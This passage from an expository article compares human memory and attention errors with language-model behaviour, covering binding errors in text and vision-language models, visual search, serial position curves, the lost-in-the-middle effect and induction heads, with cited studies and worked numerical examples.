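Here *i*<sub>P</sub>, *i*<sub>L</sub> and *i*<sub>R</sub> are the statements that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve centred on *i*<sub>P</sub> whose spread σ varies with the place in the list. δ is 1 when its two arguments are the same statement and 0 otherwise, and the *w*s are weights. The scores turn into probabilities the same way attention scores turn into weights.

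An invented example shows why the spread matters. Suppose *w*<sub>pos</sub> is 10, the positional signal points to statement 10 of 20, and the other mechanisms contribute nothing. If the spread is half a statement, statement 10 receives about 99% of the probability. If the spread is two statements, it receives 17%, and each of its neighbours receives 13%. If the lexical signal then also points to statement 10 and adds 5 to its score, its share rises from 17% to 97%.

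On a task about musicians, the fitted formula's answer probabilities scored 95% for similarity to Gemma-2-2B's, where identical distributions score 100%. A sharp positional signal alone scored 44%, below the 50% from giving every statement the same probability. The 95% is for probabilities averaged over many patched runs, so it is not the share of individual answers the formula predicts correctly.

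### Differences between models

The mix of mechanisms depends on how a model encodes position. Many models use the same encoding, called RoPE, in every attention layer. Some newer designs vary or omit it in certain layers, often those that can attend to the whole text. Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching test on 22 models in *Shifting Mechanisms*. The positional mechanism was the most common of the three in all 13 conventional models, while the lexical or reflexive mechanism was the most common in all nine newer ones. Among answers that fitted one of the three, the positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in a small Gemma-4 model.

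These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models that shared the same training setup. Removing the position encoding from the layers with access to the whole text halved the ratio of positional to other answers. Limiting some layers to nearby text did not alone lower the ratio.

Models with different designs may therefore make different binding errors. A model that relies on order should tend to confuse neighbouring statements, while one that relies on content should tend to confuse similar names.

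### Comparison with human swap errors

When Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched in an index from the middle of the list, models often gave a value from a nearby statement, much as people confuse neighbouring words in a list. This is the clearest resemblance to human swaps. But the patch had made the three signals point to three different statements. When the positional signal agreed with one of the others, the model consistently gave the right answer, so a diffuse positional signal may cause few errors in ordinary use.

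Unaltered models confuse neighbouring items in the n-back task, in which a participant sees a series of letters and says whether the current one matches the letter *n* places earlier. A lure is a letter that matches at the wrong distance. With *n* = 2, the 15 models in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* wrongly reported a match for a median of 79% of lures one place off, against 4% of other non-matching letters. People also make most of their errors on lures. However, the cue in this task is a position, as in Oberauer's word lists, while the cue in "What does Ben have?" is a name. None of these studies shows whether an unaltered model asked about Ben tends to answer with the object of someone mentioned near him. Such errors would resemble those in the moving-dot experiment, where people were more likely to swap nearby patches even though the cue was a direction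 of motion.

Models are also less accurate when cues are similar. Enouen and Galhotra placed four keys in a long text, each made of four words such as "daughter-others-prop-sudo", and asked for the value of one. As the number of words the keys shared rose from zero to three, the small conventional model's accuracy fell from 97% to 71%, while that of the model without position encoding in its whole-text layers fell from 88% to 53%. The second model's larger drop is what one would expect if reliance on content makes similar names harder to tell apart. These scores count only correct answers, so they don't show whether the wrong answers were values of the most similar key, as they would be in human swaps.

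*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a larger effect, but it is weaker evidence about binding. A model's accuracy stayed at 100% when the distracting sentences used a different label, such as "backup code", and fell almost to zero when they repeated the target sentence with a different number. In the second case, the cue matches more than one sentence, so a person with the page open might fail too.

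None of these studies tests whether similar names cause fewer swaps when the question gives the object instead of the name. Reversing the question from "What does Pete love?" to "Who loves pie?" also shifts the model from the lexical to the reflexive mechanism, so a test would need to separate the two effects. Researchers could do this by stating half the facts in the opposite order, as in "Pie is what Pete loves."

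Ravulapalli and Chadha found that models recall fewer pairs correctly as the set size grows. The distinctive human pattern, however, is that confusions among the listed items increase much faster than answers from outside the list. Testing a model for this pattern requires counting both kinds of error at several set sizes, which none of these studies does.

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) had small models read two variables and their values, separated by filler, and then report one value. Depending on the model and the amount of filler, between 65% and 100% of the errors named one of about 50 permitted values instead of something irrelevant such as punctuation. Only two of those values were in the text, so these errors can include invented answers as well as swaps, in which the model reports the other variable's value. Karim and colleagues attribute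 many of the errors to a preference for the most recent value. Such an error would count as a swap, but recency would have caused it, not similarity between the cues.

Models also make different errors from people when they repeat a string of digits. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), a special prompt brought the models' digit spans closer to human ones, but 87% of their wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. The models often reproduced the whole string with one or two wrong digits in the middle, which people rarely do. The test does not measure swaps, but it shows that models can match people's scores without making the same errors.

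*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) provides better evidence about where ordinary binding errors arise. The researchers gave 16 models eight pairs of nouns and actions, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. They trained linear probes to read the correct action from the models' activations. In the 14 models that made enough mistakes to analyse, the probes were right on about 32% of those mistakes on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight actions. When only the noun in the question changed, the probes' answers tended to change to match, so the probes were not simply picking out the last action.

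The researchers then pushed the activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, without using the correct answer. In a version with six pairs, accuracy rose in all eight models they tried, by 17 percentage points on average. The intervention also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, because the probe makes mistakes.

This resembles the retrieval explanation of human swaps, but the results support a retrieval explanation for only some of the models' binding errors. The probes failed on about two-thirds of the errors, and in those cases the binding may have been missing.

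### Mechanisms without a known human counterpart

The reflexive pointer exists because a transformer reads in one direction. In "Pete loves pie", the vector at "Pete" contains no information about "pie", so the model cannot answer "Who loves pie?" by searching for the name that carries "pie". Instead, "Pete" supplies a pointer to itself, which "pie" stores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues confirmed this mechanism by stopping the "pie" in such questions from attending to the earlier "pie" and the word after it, which reduced accuracy to 6%. For questions that rely on the lexical mechanism, the model still got 90% right when the word in the question could not attend to any of the listed items.

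A person has no obvious need for such a pointer, because someone who still remembers "Pete" when they hear "pie" can update what they know about Pete. Explanations of human swaps therefore assume one binding that works in both directions. In a model, word order can change the mechanism, even if both cues are equally clear.

Reading in one direction may also make it hard for a model to store two bindings at the same word. *Slot Machines* (2026) tested models on sentences in which a single word had to carry information about two people. The paper describes the questions as trivial for a human, but large models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B often got them wrong. A model could score up to 75% by storing one binding and guessing the other. Most models were nearly perfect on a control version without this overlap. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most consistently correct on the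 harder version, so stronger models seem able to overcome much of the problem.

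## Confused features in models that see images

Images allow a closer comparison than text, because researchers can show people and models the same picture. Most vision-language models, as models that accept images are called, have two parts. A vision encoder cuts the picture into small patches and computes a vector for each one. A language model then receives these vectors along with the words of the question. It can attend to all the vectors while it answers, so the fairest human comparison is often a search task in which the display stays in view.

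### Errors in crowded scenes

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, all now several generations old. One task was to say whether a target was present among 4 to 50 other objects. The models were always right about a green circle among red circles. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were about 90% accurate with five objects and much less accurate with more. Treisman and Gelade's feature-integration theory is based on this contrast between searching for a single feature and searching for a combination of features.

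The models also counted up to five objects well, but their accuracy fell sharply above that. People can take in about four to six objects at a glance, but must count larger groups one by one. The models counted best when every object had a different colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Similar objects evidently interfered with each other, but this interference can't have come from matching colours to the wrong shapes, since swapping the colours of two identical objects changes nothing.

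A third task came closer to testing for illusory conjunctions. The models had to list the colour and shape of every object in a scene. Campbell and colleagues counted the "feature triplets" in each scene, which are sets of three objects where one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that recombined their features might report a yellow X. Errors increased with the number of objects and the number of triplets. However, the researchers scored each list by how many edits it needed to become correct, which does not distinguish recombined features from missing or invented objects.

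In a fourth task, the models compared pairs of objects. Putting each pair in its own image raised GPT-4V's accuracy at reporting all the features from 85% to 100%.

Campbell and colleagues likened these limits to those of people who must answer too quickly to attend to each object in turn. For the search comparison, they took the human results from earlier research. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) tested 90 people with limited viewing time, such as 1.5 seconds. GPT-4o's results resembled theirs at finding the one larger circle. Extra circles made no difference when the target was much larger, but they lowered accuracy when it was only slightly larger. This task involves a single feature, size, so a decline in crowded displays does not by itself indicate a binding problem.

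### How shared codes cause interference

Suppose a system represents objects with four numbers, which stand for red, blue, square and circle. A red square is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle is (0, 1, 0, 1). Adding them gives (1, 1, 1, 1). A blue square and a red circle are (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), which also add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). A later step that receives only the sum cannot distinguish a picture of the first pair from a picture of the second.

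A separate number for each combination of colour and shape would prevent binding errors, but eight colours and eight shapes would then need 64 numbers instead of 16. What the model learned about red squares would also not carry over to red circles. Campbell and colleagues therefore see binding errors as a sign that models reuse feature codes, which helps them generalise. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found more direct evidence of this reuse in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model's vectors for two objects that shared one feature were moderately similar, as expected if features have shared codes. The overall pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from shared codes, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate codes for each combination.

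Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, give an exact definition of what the sum loses. The feature code *F* records which features appear in a scene, and the object code *O* records which combinations appear. The binding information in a representation *Z* is

I(*O*; *Z*) = H(*O*) − H(*O* | *Z*)

where H(*O*) is the uncertainty about the objects, in bits, and H(*O* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Z* is known. A stricter version, I(*O*; *Z* | *F*), leaves out whatever the features alone reveal. If the two pictures above are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about the objects, and knowing the features does not reduce it. The sum contains no binding information, while a representation that keeps the objects apart contains the full bit.

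Huang and colleagues measured this information in DINOv2-Large, a vision encoder, using pictures of 18 objects in up to six colours and six shapes. The uncertainty about the objects was 39.9 bits. The best probe recovered 19.4 bits from the single vector that summarises the picture, but a probe given all the patch vectors recovered 36.8 bits. Vision-language models usually receive the patch vectors, so their input may contain nearly all the bindings, whether or not the models use them.

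How a system combines the patches greatly affects its accuracy. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) kept the vision encoder fixed and trained small classifiers to name the colour and shape of one target among 10 to 50 distractors. An answer counted only if the classifier was also right about a second version of the picture with a different target. Classifiers that received one vector for the whole picture scored at most 3.5%, where chance was 2.8%. A classifier that first used attention to select the relevant patches scored 93.5%. On a harder task with photographs, selection raised the score from about 4% to 17%, and giving the classifier the target's location raised it only to 33%.

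Attention can also mix objects, because it takes a weighted average. In a search for a red square, for example, each object's attention score might be the number of features it shares with the target. The red square scores 2, while a red circle or a blue square scores 1. With one red circle and one blue square, the target receives 58% of the weight. With ten of each, it receives only 12%. If those twenty distractors were blue circles instead, which score 0, the target would receive 27%.

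Haputhanthri and colleagues found this kind of competition in Qwen2.5-VL. In pictures with one target and 49 distractors, the model gave more attention to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape than to those that shared neither. This measurement fits their view that such attention causes binding errors, but doesn't prove it on its own.

### Finding an object by its position

A model can avoid confusing objects if it keeps track of where each one is. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, showed Qwen2-VL-7B a grid of objects with a caption describing all but one, and the model had to describe the remaining object. Around layer 19, the vector at the end of the caption represented the undescribed object's position, and later layers represented its colour and shape. The researchers use the term "position ID" for the model's internal marker for a place,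 which does not depend on what is there. Position IDs do for images roughly what binding IDs do for text.

To test whether the model relies on these markers, they swapped the position IDs of two objects and asked for the colour of one. The swap was 93% to 99% effective at making the model give the other object's colour, depending on the pair of positions.

Position IDs were weaker when the objects shared colours and shapes. Assouel and colleagues repaired them by replacing the vector at the end of the caption with an average from scenes with more distinct objects, in which the missing object was in the same place. This recovered about half the lost accuracy:

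| Grid | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The researchers needed to know the right position to choose the replacement. The repair therefore shows that the model can often retrieve the right features once it has the right position, but it doesn't show why the model's position ID was poor, a question Assouel and colleagues leave open. They did find that words in the caption pick up positions in earlier layers, apparently by matching features in the image. If "red" matches several objects, the model may pick up the wrong position or a blend of several, which would resemble the retrieval account of human swap errors.

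Other models use position in a similar way. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied five models from three families and traced most of the position information to the vision encoder, which spreads it across the background as well as the objects. Strengthening this information across the whole image corrected up to 55% of the models' wrong answers about spatial relations in photographs. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives an informal argument that any vision-language model with position encoding will develop such markers. The argument assumes that attention concentrates on the one patch containing the object, which is harder when other objects look similar.

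### One object at a time

People can avoid many binding errors by attending to objects in turn, which takes time. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models fail because they lack this ability. In a test with 37 geometric concepts, models tended to be less accurate on those that took people longer, with a correlation of −0.73. This would also happen if the same concepts were simply difficult for both, so making a model handle objects one at a time gives better evidence.

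Haputhanthri and colleagues studied Molmo-7B, a model trained to write the coordinates of each object before giving its answer. As the model wrote each object's coordinates, its attention narrowed to that object, although its training had not directly rewarded this. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for an early object with the pattern for a later one, the model continued from the later object and skipped the objects in between.

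They then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL to search for a target. One answered immediately, and the other first listed each object's coordinates, shape and colour. Both were nearly perfect with one target. Only the version that listed objects still did well with several targets, even though extra targets should have made the search easier. That version also gave less attention to distractors than the original model did.

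Counting produced a similar contrast. The immediate-answer version, trained on pictures of up to ten objects, scored 0% on some larger sets of objects. This is weaker evidence about binding, because the model may have learned never to give a number above ten.

Training on immediate answers can generalise. Burden and colleagues trained GPT-4o to say which quarter of an image contained a target digit, and it also improved on displays with more distractors than it had seen in training. It may have helped that the answer was itself a location.

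Listing objects could help a model by giving it more computation, by leaving a written record, or by directing its attention to one object at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that writing each object's coordinates immediately before its description worked better than the alternatives they tried, including rows of dots, descriptions without coordinates, and descriptions followed by coordinates. More computation and a written record therefore do not explain the whole benefit, and choosing a location before reading off the features seems to matter.

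Serial attention helps people for a similar reason, because it keeps the features of other objects from interfering. But the benefit comes from selecting an object, and a model doesn't always have to select objects one at a time. Michalkiewicz and colleagues' classifier selected its target in a single step. People also have a reason to search serially that models lack, because human vision is sharpest over only a small area and people must move their eyes to see the rest clearly.

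### People and newer models on the same displays

In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models the same search displays, which contained up to 256 objects. The models had to answer without reasoning first. Across 18 kinds of display, the models' error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with people's.

People and models differed more in the details. One display of 128 objects had a yellow square among 64 yellow circles and 63 blue squares. In another, blue circles replaced about a third of these distractors. The second kind of display was easier for people, probably because they could ignore everything blue and check only 43 objects instead of 65, but it was harder for the models.

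The models also tended to give the same answer whether or not the target was there. In the largest displays of the first kind, they wrongly reported a yellow square on more than half the trials without one. They may have combined the yellow of a circle with the shape of a blue square, or they may have answered "present" because they were unsure. A yes-or-no question can't distinguish between these explanations. But when the models searched for a plain yellow square among textured ones, they missed about half the targets in the largest displays and almost never gave a false alarm. That target differed in a single feature, so response bias can be strong even when the task does not require binding.

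More capable models have largely overcome the failures seen in 2024 on simple displays. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o scored 50%, which is chance, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored 98%. When all the letters were black, Opus made no errors and GPT-5.5 scored 96% with 32 letters.

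GPT-5.5 wrote more reasoning tokens for larger displays, much as people take longer to search them. With coloured letters, each additional letter added about 5 tokens when the target was present and 3 when it was absent. People show the opposite order, taking about 9 milliseconds per item when the target is present and 26 when it is absent, because they check more of the display before deciding that nothing is there. GPT-5.5 showed the human order when all the letters were black, with about 4 tokens per letter when the target was present and 12.5 when it was absent, although Wick treats the reversal as a general difference between models and people.

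Opus usually wrote only about five tokens in the coloured-letter task, too few to list the objects. A model can therefore solve these displays without a written search, though this doesn't show what happens inside it. Opus failed on one task that people find easy. When asked whether there was a tilted bar in displays that contained only vertical bars, it was right on 51 of 100 trials. Only one feature matters in this task, so the errors cannot come from combining features of different objects.

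## Serial position curves in people and in models

How well people remember an item in a list depends partly on its position. Plotting accuracy against position gives a serial position curve, which is often U-shaped because people best remember the first few items (primacy) and the last few (recency). Language models can show a similar curve when researchers vary where the answer to a question appears in a long text. Psychologists learned what causes the human curve by using manipulations that change one end of it at a time, and some of these manipulations also work on models.

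### The human curve and its two ends

In 1962, Bennet Murdock gave people lists of 10 to 40 common words, at one or two seconds per word, and asked them to write down as many as they could in any order, a task called free recall. Recall dropped steeply over the first three or four words, stayed level through the middle, and rose again over about the last eight. Longer lists lowered the middle of the curve but hardly changed this final rise, called the recency effect.

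Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz showed in 1966 that different factors affect recall at the two ends of a list. Slower presentation improved recall of early and middle words but not of the last few. In another experiment, people heard 15 words and recalled them either immediately or after counting aloud for 10 or 30 seconds. Thirty seconds of counting removed the recency effect and left the rest of the curve largely intact.

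Rehearsal explains much of primacy. In a study published in 1971, Dewey Rundus asked people to rehearse lists of words aloud. They repeated the early words most often, and the more often they repeated a word, the better they recalled it. The exception was the last words, which people recalled well after few repetitions.

The two-store theory accounts for both ends of the curve. It holds that the last words are still in a short-term store when the test begins, so people can report them immediately, unless counting has displaced them. People rehearse early words more, which makes those words more likely to enter long-term memory.

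Robert Bjork and William Whitten challenged this theory in 1974. They had people do arithmetic before and after every pair of words, and again at the end of the list. The final arithmetic should have emptied the short-term store, yet the recency effect returned. Later experiments suggested that recency depends on the ratio of the gap between items to the delay before the test. If words arrive two seconds apart and the test begins one second after the last, the last word is one second old and the one before it is three seconds old, a threefold difference. After 30 more seconds of counting, their ages are 31 and 33 seconds, which are hard to tell apart. If 12 seconds of arithmetic also separate the words, their ages are 31 and 45 seconds, and the last word is easier to distinguish again.

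Temporal-context theories explain this without a separate short-term store. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, describe one of them, the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR. In CMR, a person has a slowly changing mental context, which each word updates:

*t*<sub>i</sub> = ρ · *t*<sub>i−1</sub> + β · *t*<sub>i</sub><sup>IN</sup>

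Here *t*<sub>i</sub> is the context after word *i*, and *t*<sub>i</sub><sup>IN</sup> is what that word contributes. ρ sets how much of the old context remains, and β sets how much the new word adds. Memory links each word to the context in which it appeared. At the test, the cue is the current context, which most resembles the context of the last words.

Some invented numbers show how this accounts for all three experiments. Suppose each new word cuts the match between the current context and every earlier context to 70% of its previous value, and a period of arithmetic cuts it to 30%.

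| Procedure | Match for the last word | Match for the word before it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate test | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Arithmetic at the end | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Arithmetic at the end and between words | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

CMR turns matches into recall probabilities with the same formula that turns attention scores into weights, so the difference between two matches determines how much more likely the better-matched word is to be recalled. The last word's advantage almost disappears when arithmetic follows the list, and largely returns when arithmetic also comes between the words.

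Context drift alone does not produce primacy, so full versions of CMR add stronger learning for early items. The dispute over recency also remains unsettled. People with amnesia show normal recency in an immediate test but reduced recency under continual distraction. Defenders of the two-store theory take this as evidence that a short-term store contributes to recency in the immediate test but not under continual distraction.

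### Different tests, different curves

The U-shaped curve appears mainly in free recall. With long lists, people usually report the last few words first, before recalling other words can interfere with them. In serial recall, they must start from the beginning of the list, so primacy is strong and recency often shrinks to the last word or two. In cued recall, people might study pairs such as "dog–lamp" and then have to supply "lamp" when they hear "dog". Immediate tests typically show strong recency and little primacy. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) notes that the curve is usually flatter in recognition, where people only judge whether a word was on the list, than in free recall.

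After recalling one word, people also tend to recall another from a nearby position in the list, more often a later word than an earlier one. Psychologists call this temporal contiguity. In CMR, it happens because each recalled word brings back the context in which it was studied, and that context cues the word's neighbours.

### Lost in the middle

The best-known position effect in language models comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied where that passage appeared. With 20 passages, accuracy on 2,655 questions was as follows:

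| Place of the answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | LongChat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% | 68.6% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% | 57.4% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% | 55.3% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% | 52.5% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% | 55.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.1% without any passages, which was higher than its score when the answer was in the tenth passage. Claude-1.3's accuracy varied by only about four points with the answer's position, and LongChat showed strong primacy with little recency.

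A search system had rated the wrong passages as relevant to the question. Replacing them with random passages raised accuracy but did not remove the position effect.

Liu and colleagues also tested lookup by giving models up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asking for the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect wherever the pair appeared, while the long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at its worst position. Giving the identifier before the list as well as after it raised this model's accuracy to 100%. Because a transformer reads in one direction, it can compare each pair with the requested identifier only if the identifier comes first. Similarly, a person who heard the question first could listen for the answer instead of memorizing the list. Putting the question both before and after the text did little for the questions about Wikipedia passages.

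### How strong the effect is in 2026

These models are now several generations old, and newer results vary with the task. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports no middle deficit up to 97.5% of Claude's context window when the question gave a drug, a target and an assay that together identified a single fact. Such questions make it hard to confuse one record with another.

Training on longer texts also helps. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), the Hunyuan-A13B base model initially predicted answers poorly when the relevant sentence lay 30% to 80% of the way through texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. Additional long-context training substantially reduced this deficit.

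Reasoning tasks can still show very large position effects. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) covers nine recent models and two kinds of filler. When the filler included solutions, three of the four newer releases scored within 6 percentage points of their end-of-text accuracy with the target in the middle of 64,000 tokens. When the filler contained only questions, the five models in the initial set lost 22 to 94 points at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, and all four newer releases still did worse in the middle.

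The dependence on filler suggests that position is only part of the problem. When a text is full of unanswered questions, a model may answer the wrong one even though it could have solved the right one. Placing the right question at the end would then help by marking it as the current one.

According to *The Position Curse* (2026), language models struggle to locate the last few items in a list. A model may use recent material well and still fail to identify which item was third from last.

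These results show that a model's accuracy on information in the middle of a text can be near perfect on one task and very poor on another. They all date from the first half of 2026, so they don't show how strongly position affects accuracy in the best closed models released since.

### A U-shape before training

One proposed cause is the transformer's structure. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) argues that the causal mask and residual connections give the beginning and end of a text more influence than the middle, even before training. The causal mask prevents each position from drawing on later ones, and residual connections let each layer add to a vector instead of replacing it.

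An untrained model has no reason to prefer one word to another, so attention at each position takes roughly an equal average of everything up to that point. With four tokens and one layer, the last position therefore receives 25% from each token. In a second layer, it averages four vectors that are already averages. Token 1 contributed to all four of them, and token 4 to only one. If residual connections also make each position keep half its own vector at every layer, the last token regains much of its influence:

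| Token | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 52% | 26% |
| 2 | 25% | 27% | 19% |
| 3 | 25% | 15% | 16% |
| 4 | 25% | 6% | 39% |

For a long text and *H* layers without residual connections, Chowdhury derives the influence of a token at position *x*, measured as a fraction of the text, as

ρ<sub>H</sub>(*x*) = (ln(1/*x*))<sup>*H*−1</sup> / (*H* − 1)!

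With two layers, this gives 2.3 at a tenth of the way through the sequence, 0.7 at the halfway point and 0 at the end. Residual connections add a spike at the final token.

Chowdhury tested the full theory on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network by measuring how strongly small changes at each of 2,048 positions affected the last position. The theory's ranking correlated at 0.99 with the measured ranking. Removing the model's position encoding made almost no difference. The U-shape remained after ordinary training, and the ratio of its highest point to its lowest grew from about 100 to about 1,000.

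This explains primacy better than recency. The spike covers a single token, while human recency covers several words and the last passage in Liu and colleagues' study could be 100 tokens long. In the Qwen2 network, influence spread over the final 10% to 15% of the text only through training.

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each layer in trained models relies on attention and how much on the residual connection, then used these estimates to calculate the influence of every position. Causal masking pushed influence towards the beginning of the text, while residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens pushed it towards the end. Chowdhury's finding that position encoding makes no difference applies only before training, so the two theories do not conflict on this point.

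Across 30 model-dataset pairs, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match. A calculation that left out residual connections scored 0.62. Herasimchyk and colleagues also rescaled the attention part of six models and correctly predicted the direction of changes in primacy and recency in all 24 comparisons.

However, influence and accuracy can differ widely. Chowdhury does not claim that influence measures retrieval, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave its connection to task performance for future work. In Liu and colleagues' lookup task, all the models, including two open ones with a causal mask, came close to perfect when the identifier appeared both before and after the list. Learned content matching can evidently overcome a bias towards the ends.

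A causal mask over the text isn't necessary for a U-shape either. Flan-UL2's encoder reads its input in both directions. The model's accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with position on texts no longer than those in its training, but on longer texts it too did worse in the middle.

### What training asks a model to retrieve

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) propose that models learn the serial position curve because training rewards two kinds of retrieval. Some predictions require information from anywhere in the text, and others mostly require recent information.

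Researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. In the free-recall task, the model had to output the whole list in any order. In the running-span task, it had to output only the last one to seven words, so it had to recall the final words most often. A third group of models learned both tasks.

Models trained on free recall recalled nearly everything, which left little room for primacy to appear in their accuracy. They still had a strong tendency to start their answers with the beginning of the list, although the training answers were in random order. Running-span training produced recency. Training on both tasks gave the GPT-2 models a U-shaped accuracy curve. Llama still recalled almost every word after training on both tasks, but it began its answers with words from either end of the list.

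The recency result is close to what the task required, since the models practised retrieving the last words. Primacy is more surprising, because every word matters equally in free recall. Salvatore and colleagues looked for its source by training two other designs on the same task. A recurrent network, which reads the list one word at a time, also showed primacy. T5, whose encoder reads the whole list in both directions, was about equally likely to start recall at any position and had a flat accuracy curve. This suggests that primacy comes from reading in one direction, although T5 also differs from GPT-2 in other ways.

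The researchers also examined attention sinks, which are tokens at the start of a text that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. They randomly disabled parts of the attention in the layers with the strongest sinks. This removed primacy and lowered accuracy in free recall, but had no significant effect on running span. In the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, the U-shape disappeared. This intervention is crude, but disrupting attention to the first token harmed recall of the entire list, while disrupting attention to other positions caused only local losses.

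Salvatore and colleagues see a parallel with theories that treat human memory as adapted to its uses. Recent information is more likely to be needed again, so favouring it makes sense. Another analysis found that starting from the beginning is the best strategy for recalling a whole list. On this view, the curve has the same explanation in people and models, even if attention sinks have nothing in common with rehearsal.

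People and models behave less alike than their curves suggest. People tested immediately on a long list usually begin recalling near the end, while the models trained on free recall began at the beginning. The experiments show that these demands can create a U-shape in small models, but not that they cause it in models trained on ordinary text. Salvatore and colleagues did find a U-shape when models filled in missing parts of a sequence, a task closer to ordinary training, but it was much smaller in Llama than in GPT-2.

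Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, also favours training as the explanation. People may write in ways that suit their own memories, and a model trained on their texts may pick up the same biases. Results from models of different sizes are hard to fit to any simple account, because primacy and recency don't emerge in a fixed order as models grow. In Janik's tests of the Pythia models, primacy appeared at every size, and the smallest model had no recency. In Liu and colleagues' tests of Llama-2, the smallest models had recency and almost no primacy.

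### Attention heads that resemble human recall

The most direct claim of a shared mechanism concerns induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "B C" appeared earlier and "B" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "B" and raises the probability of "C".

Ji-An and colleagues show that CMR can be written as a two-step computation similar to one kind of induction circuit. In CMR, the current word retrieves the context in which it occurred before, and that context retrieves the word that came next. In the induction circuit, one attention head finds the earlier position of the current token, and a second head uses that position to find the token that followed. The main difference is that CMR updates its context word by word, while a transformer can receive its position codes all at once.

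Researchers gave models a sequence of random tokens twice and measured where the induction heads attended during the repetition. Attention peaked just after the earlier occurrence of the current token and fell off on both sides, with more weight on later tokens than on earlier ones. This resembles the contiguity pattern in human recall. For the 20 strongest induction heads, averaged over 12 models, the context maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model of human memory fitted the attention pattern with an error of 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters.

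In most of the models, removing the 10% of heads that most resembled CMR reduced the ability to use earlier context in ordinary text more than removing random heads did. Ji-An and colleagues caution that other properties of these heads might be responsible, and that remaining heads can compensate for missing ones.

The resemblance is weaker in models' output. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave four families of models a list of 500 random words, followed by a repeat of a word from the middle of the list. Human-like recall would make the words on both sides of the repeated word more likely. In most of the models, the probability peaked sharply at the word that followed it in the list and was nearly flat elsewhere. Disabling 100 induction heads greatly reduced the peak in the models that had one.

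CMR also recalls words in their original order, without skipping any, if each new word completely replaces the old context. These models therefore behave like CMR at an extreme setting, not like the typical person.

These findings don't explain the U-shaped curve. Ji-An and colleagues measured contiguity and only suggest a link with the lost-in-the-middle effect. Bajaj and colleagues saw a slight rise in probability for the last words in three of the four model families, but no comparable rise for the first words. Induction heads may help a model move from one item to the next without determining which part of the list it remembers best.

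### Trying the human manipulations on models

If recency has the same source in people and models, unrelated material between the list and the question should remove it. Janik tested this with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The model read facts such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by filler, and then completed a sentence about one of the people. With 20 facts, its accuracy followed a clear U-shape.

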